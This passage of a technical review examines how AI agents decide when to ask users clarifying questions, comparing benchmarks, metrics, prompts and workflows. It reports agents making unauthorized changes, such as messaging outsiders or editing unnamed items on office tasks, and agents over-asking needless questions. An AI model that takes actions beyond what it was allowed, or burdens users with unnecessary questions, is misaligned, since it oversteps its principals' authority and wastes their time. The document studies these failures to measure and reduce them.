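| 1 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 41 | 32 | 100 |
| 50 | 250 | 203 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 811 | 117 | 100 |

The neutral prompt scores best of the four when a wrong guess counts as much as 1 to 7.3 questions, and the moderate prompt scores best from 7.3 to about 160. People who disagree about whether a wrong guess is as bad as 10 questions or 50 can therefore still agree on the moderate prompt. If their estimates run from 5 to 10, they need better data to choose between the two prompts. They also need to allow for error in the rates. If the moderate prompt's true false-ask rate were 20 or 28 percent instead of 24, the 7.3 threshold would become 6.3 or 8.4.

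The same method works when a test measures reward instead of how often an agent fails to ask a needed question. The next table shows the average results for the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, after subtracting the burden of their questions at different penalties per question.

| Price of one unit of burden | Never ask | One question | Two questions | Three questions | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
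| 1 point | 35.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 43.8 | **45.0** |
| 2 points | 35.4 | 39.9 | **41.1** | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| 5 points | 35.4 | **36.3** | 34.8 | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| 10 points | **35.4** | 30.4 | 24.1 | 18.2 | 5.2 |

At a penalty of 2 points per unit, the four policies that allow questions are within 1.3 points of each other, so the choice among them hardly matters. At 10 points, never asking is best, but Zhang and colleagues omit that option when they list the best budget for each penalty. These results are averages, and the best budget differs between models. GPT-6-Astra did best with a budget of three questions at every penalty they tried from 1 to 5 points. Grok-4.3 did best with no limit at 1 point and with a single question at 2 points or more.

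### What to report

Readers can apply their own prices if a test's results include:

- The number of complete and incomplete tasks, and how many of each the agent asked about. These counts give both error rates, and readers can substitute their own share of incomplete tasks.
- The average number of questions and of messages in an asking run, separately for complete and incomplete tasks.
- Success on the incomplete tasks with the ask tool, without it, and with all the information supplied. This shows how often silent guesses succeed and how much the answers help.
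- The results of never asking on the same tasks and, if possible, of always asking.
- The price ratios at which the preferred agent changes, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in the error rates.

If the team also publishes a single score, it should state the prices and the share of incomplete tasks behind it.

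## Judging whether the questions are the right ones

Agents that ask equally often can differ in how much they learn. Vijayvargiya and colleagues showed this by requiring six models to ask about shortened software issues. They measured what each agent learned by converting both the shortened issue and everything the agent knew after the user's replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning. A larger distance between the two lists means the agent gained more new information.

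| Model | Questions per issue | Information gained | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 | 41.8% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 | 46% |

Qwen 3 Coder asked about 50 percent more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but got only about 5 percent more information. Llama 3.1 70B asked 2.6 questions per issue and got the least information (0.101). Its questions were often general, such as whether any workarounds existed.

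This distance measures how much new information an agent received, but not whether it was useful. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained as much information as Sonnet 3.5 (0.135) but solved only 26.8 percent of the issues. Haiku is also weaker at programming, so the share of issues solved doesn't measure the quality of the questions alone.

### Five tests for a question

A more informative approach is to check each question directly. These five tests cover most of what can go wrong:

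| Test | A question about the order server that fails it |
|---|---|
| It addresses a real gap | "Does the server crash on empty orders?" |
| The answer would change the result | "Which customer reported the crash?" |
| The user can answer it | "What is in the parser's buffer when it crashes?" |
| The agent could not have found the answer itself | "Which file handles incoming orders?" |
| It asks one thing | "How should the server treat empty, duplicate and late orders, and who should get an alert?" |

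The question "Should the server reject empty orders?" passes all five tests, unless the neighboring code already answers it. Question precision covers only the first test, because it compares each question with a list of known gaps. For the other four, someone has to work out what the agent would do with different answers, what the user knows and what the files contain.

### Which missing information changes the result

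In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which types of information make the most difference to a coding agent. They had GPT-5 rewrite the issues in SWE-bench Verified so that each version lacked one to three types, such as the error message or the steps for reproducing the bug. An agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, then attempted 700 of these versions without asking any questions. It solved 23.7 percent of them, compared with 43.8 percent when it had the full issues.

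When a version lacks several types of information at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. The researchers estimated each type's effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each type adds over every order in which the types could be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 10 percent of the time with neither the error message nor the expected behavior, 30 percent with only the message, 20 percent with only the behavior and 50 percent with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25. The behavior adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

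The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the types of information present, and used Shapley values to measure how important each type was to its predictions. The table compares each type's importance with how often GPT-5 asked about it in a later test.

| Type of information | Share of total importance | Share of GPT-5's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | 34% | 10% |
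| Implementation details | 18% | 16% |
| Version and environment | 16% | 20% |
| Reproduction steps | 14% | 30% |
| Expected behavior | 11% | 22% |
| External references | 7% | 2% |

GPT-5 asked most about reproduction steps and rarely about errors. This looks like a poor use of its questions, but the ranking of information types is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The averages would also count a type of information that lowered success the same as one that raised it by the same amount.

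The ranking also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that the desired behavior helped agents fix bugs, while reproduction steps and environment details did not. This may be because the agents differed. Seed OSS 36B could take only 30 steps, so it may have needed an error message that a stronger agent would have obtained by running the code.

*Asking What Matters* also argues that people tend to omit the less useful information, but its figures conflict. A table lists error information as missing from 65 percent of 112 badly underspecified issues and expected behavior as missing from 33 percent, while the text reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, people most often omit the most important type of information.

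In the planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, the three models that asked regularly learned the facts that changed the best plan only slightly more often than the look-alikes that did not. That comparison includes facts that the simulated user volunteered. A stricter count includes only the facts that a question targeted:

| Model | Plan-changing facts: learned | Plan-changing facts: asked about | Look-alikes: learned | Look-alikes: asked about |
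|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 39% | 41% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 36% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 36% | 38% | 29% |

By either count, the models prefer useful facts to look-alikes by 5 to 12 points. Even this small preference is uncertain, because for all three models the 95 percent confidence interval for useful facts learned overlaps the one for look-alikes learned. On 17 of the larger problems, Gemini and DeepSeek asked about look-alikes slightly more often than about useful facts.

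Each agent had access to a solver and could have done better by planning the rides twice, once with vehicle 1 returning at 10:00 and once with a later return. It could then have asked about the return time only if the best plan changed. Tang and colleagues propose an agent that ranks its questions this way but have not tested one.

### Which questions a user can answer

In the second part of *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 then judged each question by comparing the shortened issue with the original. A question was answerable if only the original contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, and unanswerable if neither contained it. In a later test on 250 issues, only 37 percent of GPT-5's questions and 34 percent of nano's were answerable.

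One issue reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit in the generated file or came from "glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program inserts. Few people who report such a bug would know. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, DeepSeek-V2 also asked detailed questions about implementation that the user often couldn't answer. The Claude models asked more about the expected behavior and the visible failure.

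A statistical comparison found 60 characteristics that distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, though the differences were small. The researchers grouped them into four pieces of advice:

- **Ask for evidence the user can copy**, such as a stack trace, instead of an explanation of the program's internal workings.
- **Ask for a precise value**, such as the Python version in use, instead of a judgment about which version would be best.
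- **Ask for the smallest useful example**, such as a ten-line script, instead of a description of the whole system.
- **Ask about something the user can do or see**, such as the output of a test command, instead of what would happen if the code were different.

The original issue doesn't reliably show what a user knows. A user who never mentioned a Python version could look it up in seconds, but the judge would mark the question as unanswerable. Some answerable questions are also unnecessary, such as those a coding agent can usually answer by running the test command itself.

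These criteria only partly explain how much a set of questions helps. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked almost the same number of questions, 5.1 and 5.2 per issue. The coding agent solved 35.6 percent of the 250 issues with answers to GPT-5's questions, 29.6 percent with answers to nano's, and 22.4 percent without questions. Yet GPT-5's questions were only slightly more answerable than nano's, and both models asked about equally important types of information. The 15-issue difference between them could be due to chance. Better evidence for the criteria comes from a small model that Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained to follow them. It matched GPT-5's success with only 3.0 questions per issue.

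### What the agent could have found itself

Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the efficiency of the two Claude Sonnet models to exploring the code before asking questions. The models then asked mainly about what they could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked questions immediately, including some about details they could have found in the code.

The same experiment also shows how often each agent got file locations from the user:

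| Model | Issues where the user gave locations | Solved without them | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 44% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 38% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 19% | 48% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 4% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 still asked the user for code locations despite its own exploration, and it got them more often than Qwen did. Qwen often searched the code again after the user had told it where to look, so those questions wasted the user's time.

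For DeepSeek-V2 and Haiku, however, the locations may have been worth asking for. Both solved more issues when they had the locations, perhaps because they were poor at searching the code. The comparison isn't controlled, since each model chose when to ask, but it suggests that the fourth test depends on the agent.

### Faults that a language model found in agents' questions

Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for seven kinds of fault in the MCP-Atlas runs where an agent asked a question. The table shows the four most relevant. A run can have several faults, so the rows do not add up to 100 percent.

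| Model | Runs with a question | Badly formed | Wrong target | Too many questions | Too few questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% |

The other three kinds were asking at the wrong time, misunderstanding the answer and failing to use it properly. Asking too many questions, which the paper calls over-clarification, covers repeated questions, questions about something the task already stated, and sets of three or more questions that brought little improvement. GPT-5.2 over-clarified in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked questions, or about 106 runs, compared with about 11 for Gemini 3 Flash. But it also asked too few questions in 21 percent, so the same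 agent can make both errors on different tasks.

The last column understates how often the Gemini models under-asked, because the table leaves out the runs in which they asked nothing. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in more than half of its 300 runs.

All these labels are one language model's judgments, and their definitions partly depend on the run's outcome. The judge labeled over-clarification in 46 percent of GPT-5.2's failed runs, which implies a rate of about 31 percent in its successful ones. This difference doesn't by itself show that excessive questions lead to failure, because a run can get the label when the agent asks several questions without much benefit, which is more likely in a run that fails.

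The "badly formed" column is the hardest to take at face value. The most common fault was the compound question, which combines questions the judge thought the agent should have asked separately. The judge found a badly formed question in nearly every run in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. But asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 32 points, as large a gain as any of the five models had, so its compound questions can't have done much harm.

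### One question at a time or several together

Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* for combining questions. When a request lacked both a data type and a sort order, GPT5-Coder tended to ask about both in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about the data type, wait for the reply and only then identify the missing sort order. The combined message takes longer to read, but it interrupts the user only once.

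Asking questions one at a time is better when one answer affects the next question. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to rank a museum's artifacts by how urgently they needed care. It planned five questions, including which score to use and how to calculate one part of a particular score. The user chose a different score, so the agent dropped the question about the calculation. Another reply revealed that the chosen score had its own formula, so the agent added a question about that.

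An agent can therefore ask independent questions together and wait to ask any that depend on an earlier answer. In the order server example, it should ask whether to reject empty orders before asking how to word the error message, because no error message is needed if the server returns an empty receipt instead.

### Scores for asking early

ClarEval's 2,250 requests come from 750 programming problems. For each problem, the designers made one version without the goal, one without some technical details and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. A script plays the user, and the benchmark scores an agent's questions in three main ways:

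- **Key question coverage** is the share of the user's hidden goals that the agent's questions cover.
- **Missing premises recall** is the share of missing technical details that the agent obtains during the conversation.
- **Average turns to clarify** is the average turn in which the agent obtained each detail.

The average number of turns can make an agent that learns little look efficient, because the average excludes details the agent never obtained. Aider-GPT5 took 1.6 turns on average, close to GPT5-Coder's 1.5, but it obtained only 40 percent of the missing details, compared with 95 percent for GPT5-Coder. A fourth score, efficiency-adjusted recall, corrects this. A detail counts as 1 if the agent obtains it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0 if it never does. GPT5-Coder scores 0.72 and Aider-GPT5 scores 0.29.

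None of these scores penalizes irrelevant questions. The paper claims that key question coverage discourages excessive questions, but its formula measures only recall, so an agent could score well by putting twenty guesses in its first message. The coverage results are also hard to interpret. An agent should cover at least as many key questions over a whole conversation as in its first message, but all eleven scored lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test.

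*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalizes irrelevant questions. Its 419 programming tasks each have one to three gaps, and in each turn the agent must either ask exactly one question or submit its code. A question in turn *i* that addresses a new gap earns 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the "turn-discounted key question rate" (TKQR) is the total divided by the most the agent could have earned with that number of questions. "Optimal round adherence" (ORA) compares the number of rounds with an ideal of one per gap plus one for submitting the code. It equals 1 at the ideal and falls to 0.5 when the agent is off by half the ideal number.

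On a task with three gaps, the formulas give these scores to four invented agents, counting the submission as a round:

| What the agent asks before submitting | Gaps addressed | TKQR | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three relevant questions | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One relevant, one irrelevant, two relevant | 3 of 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| One relevant question | 1 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three irrelevant questions | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

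The third agent gets a perfect TKQR despite ignoring two gaps, because the formula compares it only with other agents that ask one question. The fourth gets a perfect ORA without learning anything. A designer who uses these scores should report both, along with gap recall.

Fang and colleagues tested six models and found that the ones that were good at programming did not always ask good questions. Extra reasoning improved the models' code but barely helped them find gaps in the tasks. Their questions also became much worse as the number of gaps increased. Like ClarEval, Fang and colleagues' benchmark contains only incomplete tasks, so neither can be used to measure a false-ask rate.

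### Whether more questions help

In *Asking What Matters*, success leveled off as the number of questions per issue rose, while the share of answerable questions fell. The researchers suggest that irrelevant or unusable information in the agent's context cancels out the benefit of the extra questions. But the models chose how many questions to ask, and may have asked more about issues that were harder to fix. In that case, the same pattern would appear even if every question helped.

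Li, Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the number of questions themselves. Their agent turned plain-English requests into SQL database queries. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the simulated user on 171 tasks, with an average of 3.6 known gaps each. The researchers told the agent to ask 2, 4, 6 or 10 questions before submitting its query. Accuracy was 64.9 percent with two questions and 88.9 percent with ten.

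The later questions were less useful. When told to ask ten, the agent asked about 9.5 per task, of which 4.8 were about a known gap, 2.9 were about minor details and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer. This was about 7.5 more questions per task than when it was told to ask two, and accuracy rose by 24 points, so each additional correct query took about 31 more questions. If each question takes the user 5 minutes, that is more than two and a half hours.

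When the agent could decide how many questions to ask, it averaged 2.3 and got 74.3 percent of the queries right, compared with 64.9 percent when it was told to ask two. This may be because it could ask more on the tasks that needed it. But it often stopped too early. When the researchers told it to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 per task but asked only 3.3. After a few replies, it often became confident enough to submit its query without asking the rest.

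To prevent this, the researchers built PlanPool, which stores the planned questions in the harness and blocks submission until the agent has asked or deliberately dropped each one. On the same 171 tasks, PlanPool raised the number of questions to 4.2 and accuracy to 81.3 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the planning instruction alone. On another 225 tasks, the agent asked about 85 percent of the gaps with PlanPool, compared with 69 percent when unprompted. The number of questions rose from 2.0 to 3.6, but accuracy was 67.1 percent either way.

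Not every known gap needed a question. On the 171 tasks, the unprompted agent left at least one gap unaddressed in 57 percent of cases and still wrote a correct query in 70 percent of those. Li, Gong and colleagues regard these successes as unverified assumptions that happened to be right. Some probably were, but a success rate this high suggests the agent could often infer the missing information from the database or common sense.

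The findings on databases, software issues and planning are consistent with each other if agents make two separate mistakes, stopping too early and choosing their questions badly. Database tasks had only three or four gaps each, so ten questions covered most of them even though half of the questions did not address a gap. The researchers had also kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the answers. The larger planning problems had many flights, vessels or workers to ask about, so even 11 questions did not uncover most of the important facts. In *Asking What Matters*, the models wrote all their questions before the coding agent started work, so they could not use one reply to choose the next question.

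A team can find out which mistake its agent makes by running the same incomplete tasks three ways: letting the agent decide how much to ask, telling it to ask more, and supplying every answer. In the database study, accuracy was 74 percent when the agent decided and 89 percent when it had to ask ten questions. It would have been close to 100 percent with every answer supplied, because of how the researchers selected the tasks. Asking more questions therefore recovered about 15 of the 26 missing points. If extra questions recover little of the shortfall and few of them ask about information missing from the request, the agent needs better questions rather than more of them. The team should also try the instruction to ask more on complete tasks, as a control.

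## Changing how often an agent asks through instructions and workflow

An instruction that makes an agent more willing to ask reduces missed questions but increases unnecessary ones, and an instruction that makes it less willing does the opposite. An instruction can also change the agent's ability to tell complete tasks from incomplete ones (its discrimination), and better discrimination can reduce both errors. Telling an agent to ask more often will probably just make it more willing to ask. Telling it to search the files before asking might improve its discrimination.

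### Willingness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sounds and lights, offers a way to measure the two separately. Suppose every request gives the agent some impression of how incomplete it is, and the agent asks when that impression passes a threshold. Incomplete requests give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold makes the agent more willing to ask about everything. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, called d′ ("d-prime"). If the impressions in each group follow a normal curve of the same width,

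d′ = *z*(1 − *M*) − *z*(*F*),

where *F* and *M* are the false-ask and missed-ask rates, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve (the NORM.S.INV function in a spreadsheet). An agent that asks equally often on complete and incomplete tasks has a d′ of 0.

The eager and reluctant agents invented earlier, with error rates of 40 and 10 percent and of 10 and 40 percent, both have a d′ of 1.5. They could be the same agent with two different thresholds. Here is what three new instructions might do to the reluctant one:

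| Instruction | False-ask rate | Missed-ask rate | Difference in ask rates | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 40% | 50 points | 1.5 |
| A | 25% | 20% | 55 points | 1.5 |
| B | 1% | 79% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70 points | 2.1 |

Only instruction C improved the agent's discrimination. The difference in ask rates always shrinks when an agent asks about almost nothing or almost everything, so the smaller difference under instruction B doesn't show that B damaged discrimination. The strongest prompt that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried improved Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination, raising its d′ from about 1.6 to 2.8. The formula for d′ fails if either ask rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, and its assumption that the curves have equal width may be wrong. But if both error rates fall, discrimination has improved whatever the shape of the curves.

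The wording of an instruction gives some idea of which change to expect. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for users of OpenAI's Codex, suggests rules for AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. One rule tells the agent to ask if the operating system, runtime or dependencies are unstated. Most requests, including complete ones, leave these out, and the agent can usually find them in the project, so this rule would mainly add false asks. A second rule tells the agent to ask when the code and documentation can't resolve an ambiguity, which has a better chance of improving discrimination. The article doesn't test either rule.

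### Telling the agent how busy its user is

Pu and colleagues added one of three notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt and ran the agent three times on each of the 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks. The "supervisor" note described a user waiting in a live session to answer. The "standard assistant" note described a user who was working on other things but available. The "busy executive" note described a user who was not to be disturbed unless guessing would lead to a factual failure. Without the ask tool, the agent's average checkpoint score was 39.3 percent.

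| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked 142 more questions with the waiting user than with the busy one and scored 8.9 points higher. Over 300 runs, that gain equals the checkpoints of about 27 tasks, or roughly five extra questions for each task's worth of checkpoints gained. By the order server's figures, five questions take the user 25 minutes and a failure takes 60, so the extra questions were worth asking. The note about an available user looks less useful. It added 55 questions to the original prompt's total and raised the score by only half a point, which could be noise.

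Besides describing the user's schedule, the first note said "Do not guess", and the last told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the user's availability from the effect of these instructions. The shared part of the prompt also said that the task might lack critical information, so even the agent without a note had a reason to ask.

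The number of questions also depended on the gap. It ranged from 0.99 per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user to 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy one. Pu and colleagues read this as evidence that the agent has good intuition about which questions are optional. But the two figures differ in both the task and the note, so we need to compare the notes on the same kind of task. If divergent tasks fall between the other two kinds, we can estimate from the totals that switching from the waiting to the busy user reduced questions by about 40 to 55 percent on outcome-critical tasks and about 55 to 70 percent on benign ones.

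A lower willingness to ask produces that pattern even if the agent is no better at telling incomplete tasks from complete ones. The reluctant agent asks a third less often than the eager one on incomplete tasks and three-quarters less often on complete ones, although both have the same d′. The busy note probably worked mostly by making the agent less willing to ask, and it suppressed many necessary questions.

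### Planning, reasoning and self-review

An agent's workflow can also change the questions it asks. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on their 85 incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany with four workflows. In CodeAct, the default, the agent acts by writing and running code. ReAct adds written reasoning before each action, Reflexion has the agent assess its work after acting, and Plan & Execute has it write a plan first.

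| Workflow | Asked, outcome-critical tasks | Asked, benign tasks | Questions per asking run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 74% | 58% | 1.8 |
| ReAct | 68% | 61% | 1.9 |
| Reflexion | 68% | 55% | 2.1 |
| Plan & Execute | 77% | 88% | 2.5 |

Pu and colleagues suggest that explicit planning brings more uncertainty to the surface, but it mostly added unnecessary questions. If we count benign tasks as complete, planning lowered the missed-ask rate by 3 percentage points and raised the false-ask rate by 30. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks, the break-even formula for two prompts gives 1 + 30/3 = 11, so planning is worthwhile only if a wrong guess is more than 11 times as bad as a question. If a tenth of tasks are incomplete, the threshold rises to 91 times.

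The extra questions barely helped on the outcome-critical tasks. With the ask tool, the planning agent solved 18.4 percent of them and the default agent 17.5 percent. The 30-point rise on benign tasks is uncertain because there are only 15 of them, but nothing in these results suggests that planning helped the agent recognize which tasks were incomplete. Li, Gong and colleagues got better database queries by having an agent plan its questions, but all of their tasks had gaps, so they could not see whether planning also led the agent to ask more when nothing was missing.

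### Asking for confirmation or listing changes first

An instruction can also name the actions that require a question. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tried two such policies on 115 of SABench's office tasks, 45 ambiguous and 70 clear. The confirmation policy, described earlier, told the agent to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. The preview policy told it to list every change it intended to make before making any. The harness did not enforce either policy.

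Each cell below shows how many of the 115 runs included an unauthorized change, then how many of the 70 clear tasks the agent completed.

| Model | No policy | Confirmation | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 / 65 | 6 / 46 | 15 / 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29 / 63 | 14 / 47 | 23 / 55 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 28 / 67 | 8 / 52 | 15 / 65 |

These counts only approximate the two errors. The unauthorized changes include failures to ask on ambiguous tasks, but also unrequested extras on clear tasks, such as commenting on a linked ticket after replying to a customer. The study doesn't report unnecessary questions for each policy, so the drop in completed clear tasks has to serve as a proxy.

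Requiring confirmation prevented 15 to 20 runs with unauthorized changes per model but left about as many additional clear tasks unfinished (15 to 19). We would expect this from the policy's wording. If the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's complaint, the agent must ask for permission it already has, because the reply goes to an outsider. Exempting actions that the user explicitly requested might avoid some of these questions, but the study did not test this.

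Preview did much better with Qwen, preventing unauthorized changes in 13 runs but losing two clear tasks. Perhaps writing the list made the agent notice changes nobody had requested. For GPT-5.4 and Kimi, the drop in unauthorized changes was smaller and could be due to chance. A team worried mainly about messages to outsiders may still prefer confirmation, which cut the share of runs with an unauthorized change visible outside the workspace from 12–16 percent to 0–3.5 percent.

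### A second agent that looks for gaps

A single agent has to notice missing information while also fixing the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, give these tasks to separate agents. An "intent agent" reads the record of what has happened so far and looks for missing information, while a main agent explores the project and edits the code. They tested this system in OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SWE-bench Verified issues with information removed.

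| Setup | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete issue, no questions possible | 54.8% |
| One agent, told to check for gaps at every turn | 61.2% |
| Separate intent agent | 69.4% |
| One agent, told that the issue is incomplete and that it must ask | 70.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.8% |

The two-agent system recovered nearly all the lost success without anyone telling it which issues needed a question. It asked on 68.8 percent of them, with about three questions each. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* gives enough of the breakdown to work out how well it chose:

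| | Issues | Solved with no questions possible | Solved by the two-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asked | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
| System did not ask | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

The system mostly skipped questions where not asking did no harm, and success rose by 22 points where it asked. These results are better evidence than a high ask rate that the system can tell when information is missing, but they aren't conclusive. An agent that asked about every difficult issue, whether or not anything was missing, could produce similar results. The data also cover only incomplete issues, so they include no false-ask rate.

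The timing of the questions may explain part of the gain. The single agent asked 44 percent of its questions late in the run, when it had probably already committed to an approach. The two-agent system asked 85 percent of its questions in the early and middle parts.

The model also affects how often the system asks, even when the share of issues solved stays the same. With Kimi K2.6, the two-agent system again solved 69.4 percent of the issues, but it asked on 87 percent of them and asked more than three times as many questions in total.

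The advantage was much smaller when another group retested the method on short programming problems. Adding an intent agent made the agents more willing to ask. It raised gap recall from 19 to 24 percent, averaged over four models, but lowered question precision (the share of questions that addressed a known gap) from 42 to 33 percent. The result might be weaker because short problems lack the long record that an intent agent can read in a large project.

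### Checking whether an answer would change the code

That retest comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, whose own method attacks discrimination more directly. Before the agent may ask a question, CONTRA writes programs for two possible answers and checks whether they behave differently. It needs no training and works in five steps:

1. **Collect many candidate questions.** The model proposes questions in rounds, sometimes seeing the existing list and sometimes starting afresh, and merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds with nothing new or at a fixed limit. For each question, it writes two plausible answers that differ in nothing else.
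2. **Check relevance.** The question has to concern behavior that the request requires. A question about variable names fails.
3. **Check whether the request already answers it.** To reject a question here, the model must quote text from the request that supports one answer and rules out the other.
4. **Compare programs.** The model writes three programs for each answer and at least seven test inputs, and runs all six programs on every input. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. The question passes if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
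5. **Choose what to ask.** After each reply, the model looks at the remaining questions again and either picks one or stops. Fang and colleagues allowed at most five.

Suppose the question is whether the server should reject empty orders. Given an empty order, all three programs written for "yes" return an error message. Two of the programs written for "no" return an empty receipt, and the third crashes because of a bug. The majority output for "yes" differs from the majority output for "no", so the question passes. An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request and asks a question when their outputs differ, so a bug like this one could trigger a question even if the request had no gap.

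The program comparison applies the rule that a question has no value if its answer would change nothing. It leaves out the rest of the calculation, so a question passes even if one of the answers is very unlikely or the user wouldn't care about the difference. A useful question about empty orders can also fail if none of the test inputs is an empty order.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 incomplete and 80 complete tasks from ClarifyCodeBench, which most of the same researchers built. Their precision counts only the first question about each gap and includes questions asked on complete tasks, which closes two loopholes in HiL-Bench's version of Ask-F1. The averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were:

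| Method | Question precision | Gap recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Separate intent agent | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA was the only method that improved on the plain prompt in both precision and recall. A comparison using a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, also measured false asks, which are questions about complete tasks. CONTRA and Claude Code each asked on 5 percent of the complete tasks, and OpenHands asked on 32.5 percent. CONTRA resolved 21 percent of the known gaps, compared with 6 percent for Claude Code and 8 percent for OpenHands. CONTRA resolved more gaps without more false asks, which suggests that it better distinguishes incomplete tasks from complete ones. However, 5 percent is only 4 of 80 tasks, and the true rate could be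 from about 2 to 12 percent.

The extra questions had surprisingly little effect on the code. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised gap recall from 15 percent with the plain prompt to 37 percent, but the share of incomplete tasks solved rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share rose from 56.1 to 57.3 percent. Either the models had guessed many of the missing details correctly or the tests didn't check them. A capable model can evidently fill many of the known gaps without asking, so a higher Ask-F1 on this benchmark is weak evidence that users would be better off.

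Removing one step at a time with GPT-5-mini showed which ones matter most:

| Version of CONTRA | Question precision | Gap recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36.2% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Without the relevance check | 31.3% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| Without checking whether the request answers the question | 26.5% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
| Without comparing programs | 28.0% | 38.9% | 32.6% |
| Without choosing again after each reply | 21.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

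The two most valuable steps were rereading the request and reconsidering the list after each reply. Neither requires running code, so a team could try them on office or research tasks, where there are no programs to compare. The program comparison takes the most computation because it needs six programs for every question that reaches that step. A faster version picks a question first and checks only that one, which cut the number of checks by 66 to 96 percent. Ask-F1 changed by no more than 1.8 points for three of the models but fell from 50.5 to 35.7 percent for Gemini.

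Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that reports the agent's choices after the work instead of asking beforehand. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to add Brotli compression support to a Python library, and the report showed, among other things, that the feature needed a newer version of another package than the library required. On 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 choices the plugin listed were missing from the agent's own account. A report doesn't delay the task, but an average of more than six choices per task is a lot to read when each task changes a single function and half of the requests were labeled complete.

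### A tuning procedure

These experiments suggest the following way to adjust an agent:

1. **Split the tasks.** Take matched complete and incomplete tasks and set half aside. Keep all versions of a template, or all tasks from one project, in the same half. *Task Success Is Not Enough* recommends splitting by template for anyone who trains on SABench, and tuning a prompt carries the same risk of fitting the wording of particular tasks.
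2. **Measure both errors** with the current instructions on the tuning half. Read the unnecessary questions and the runs in which the agent should have asked.
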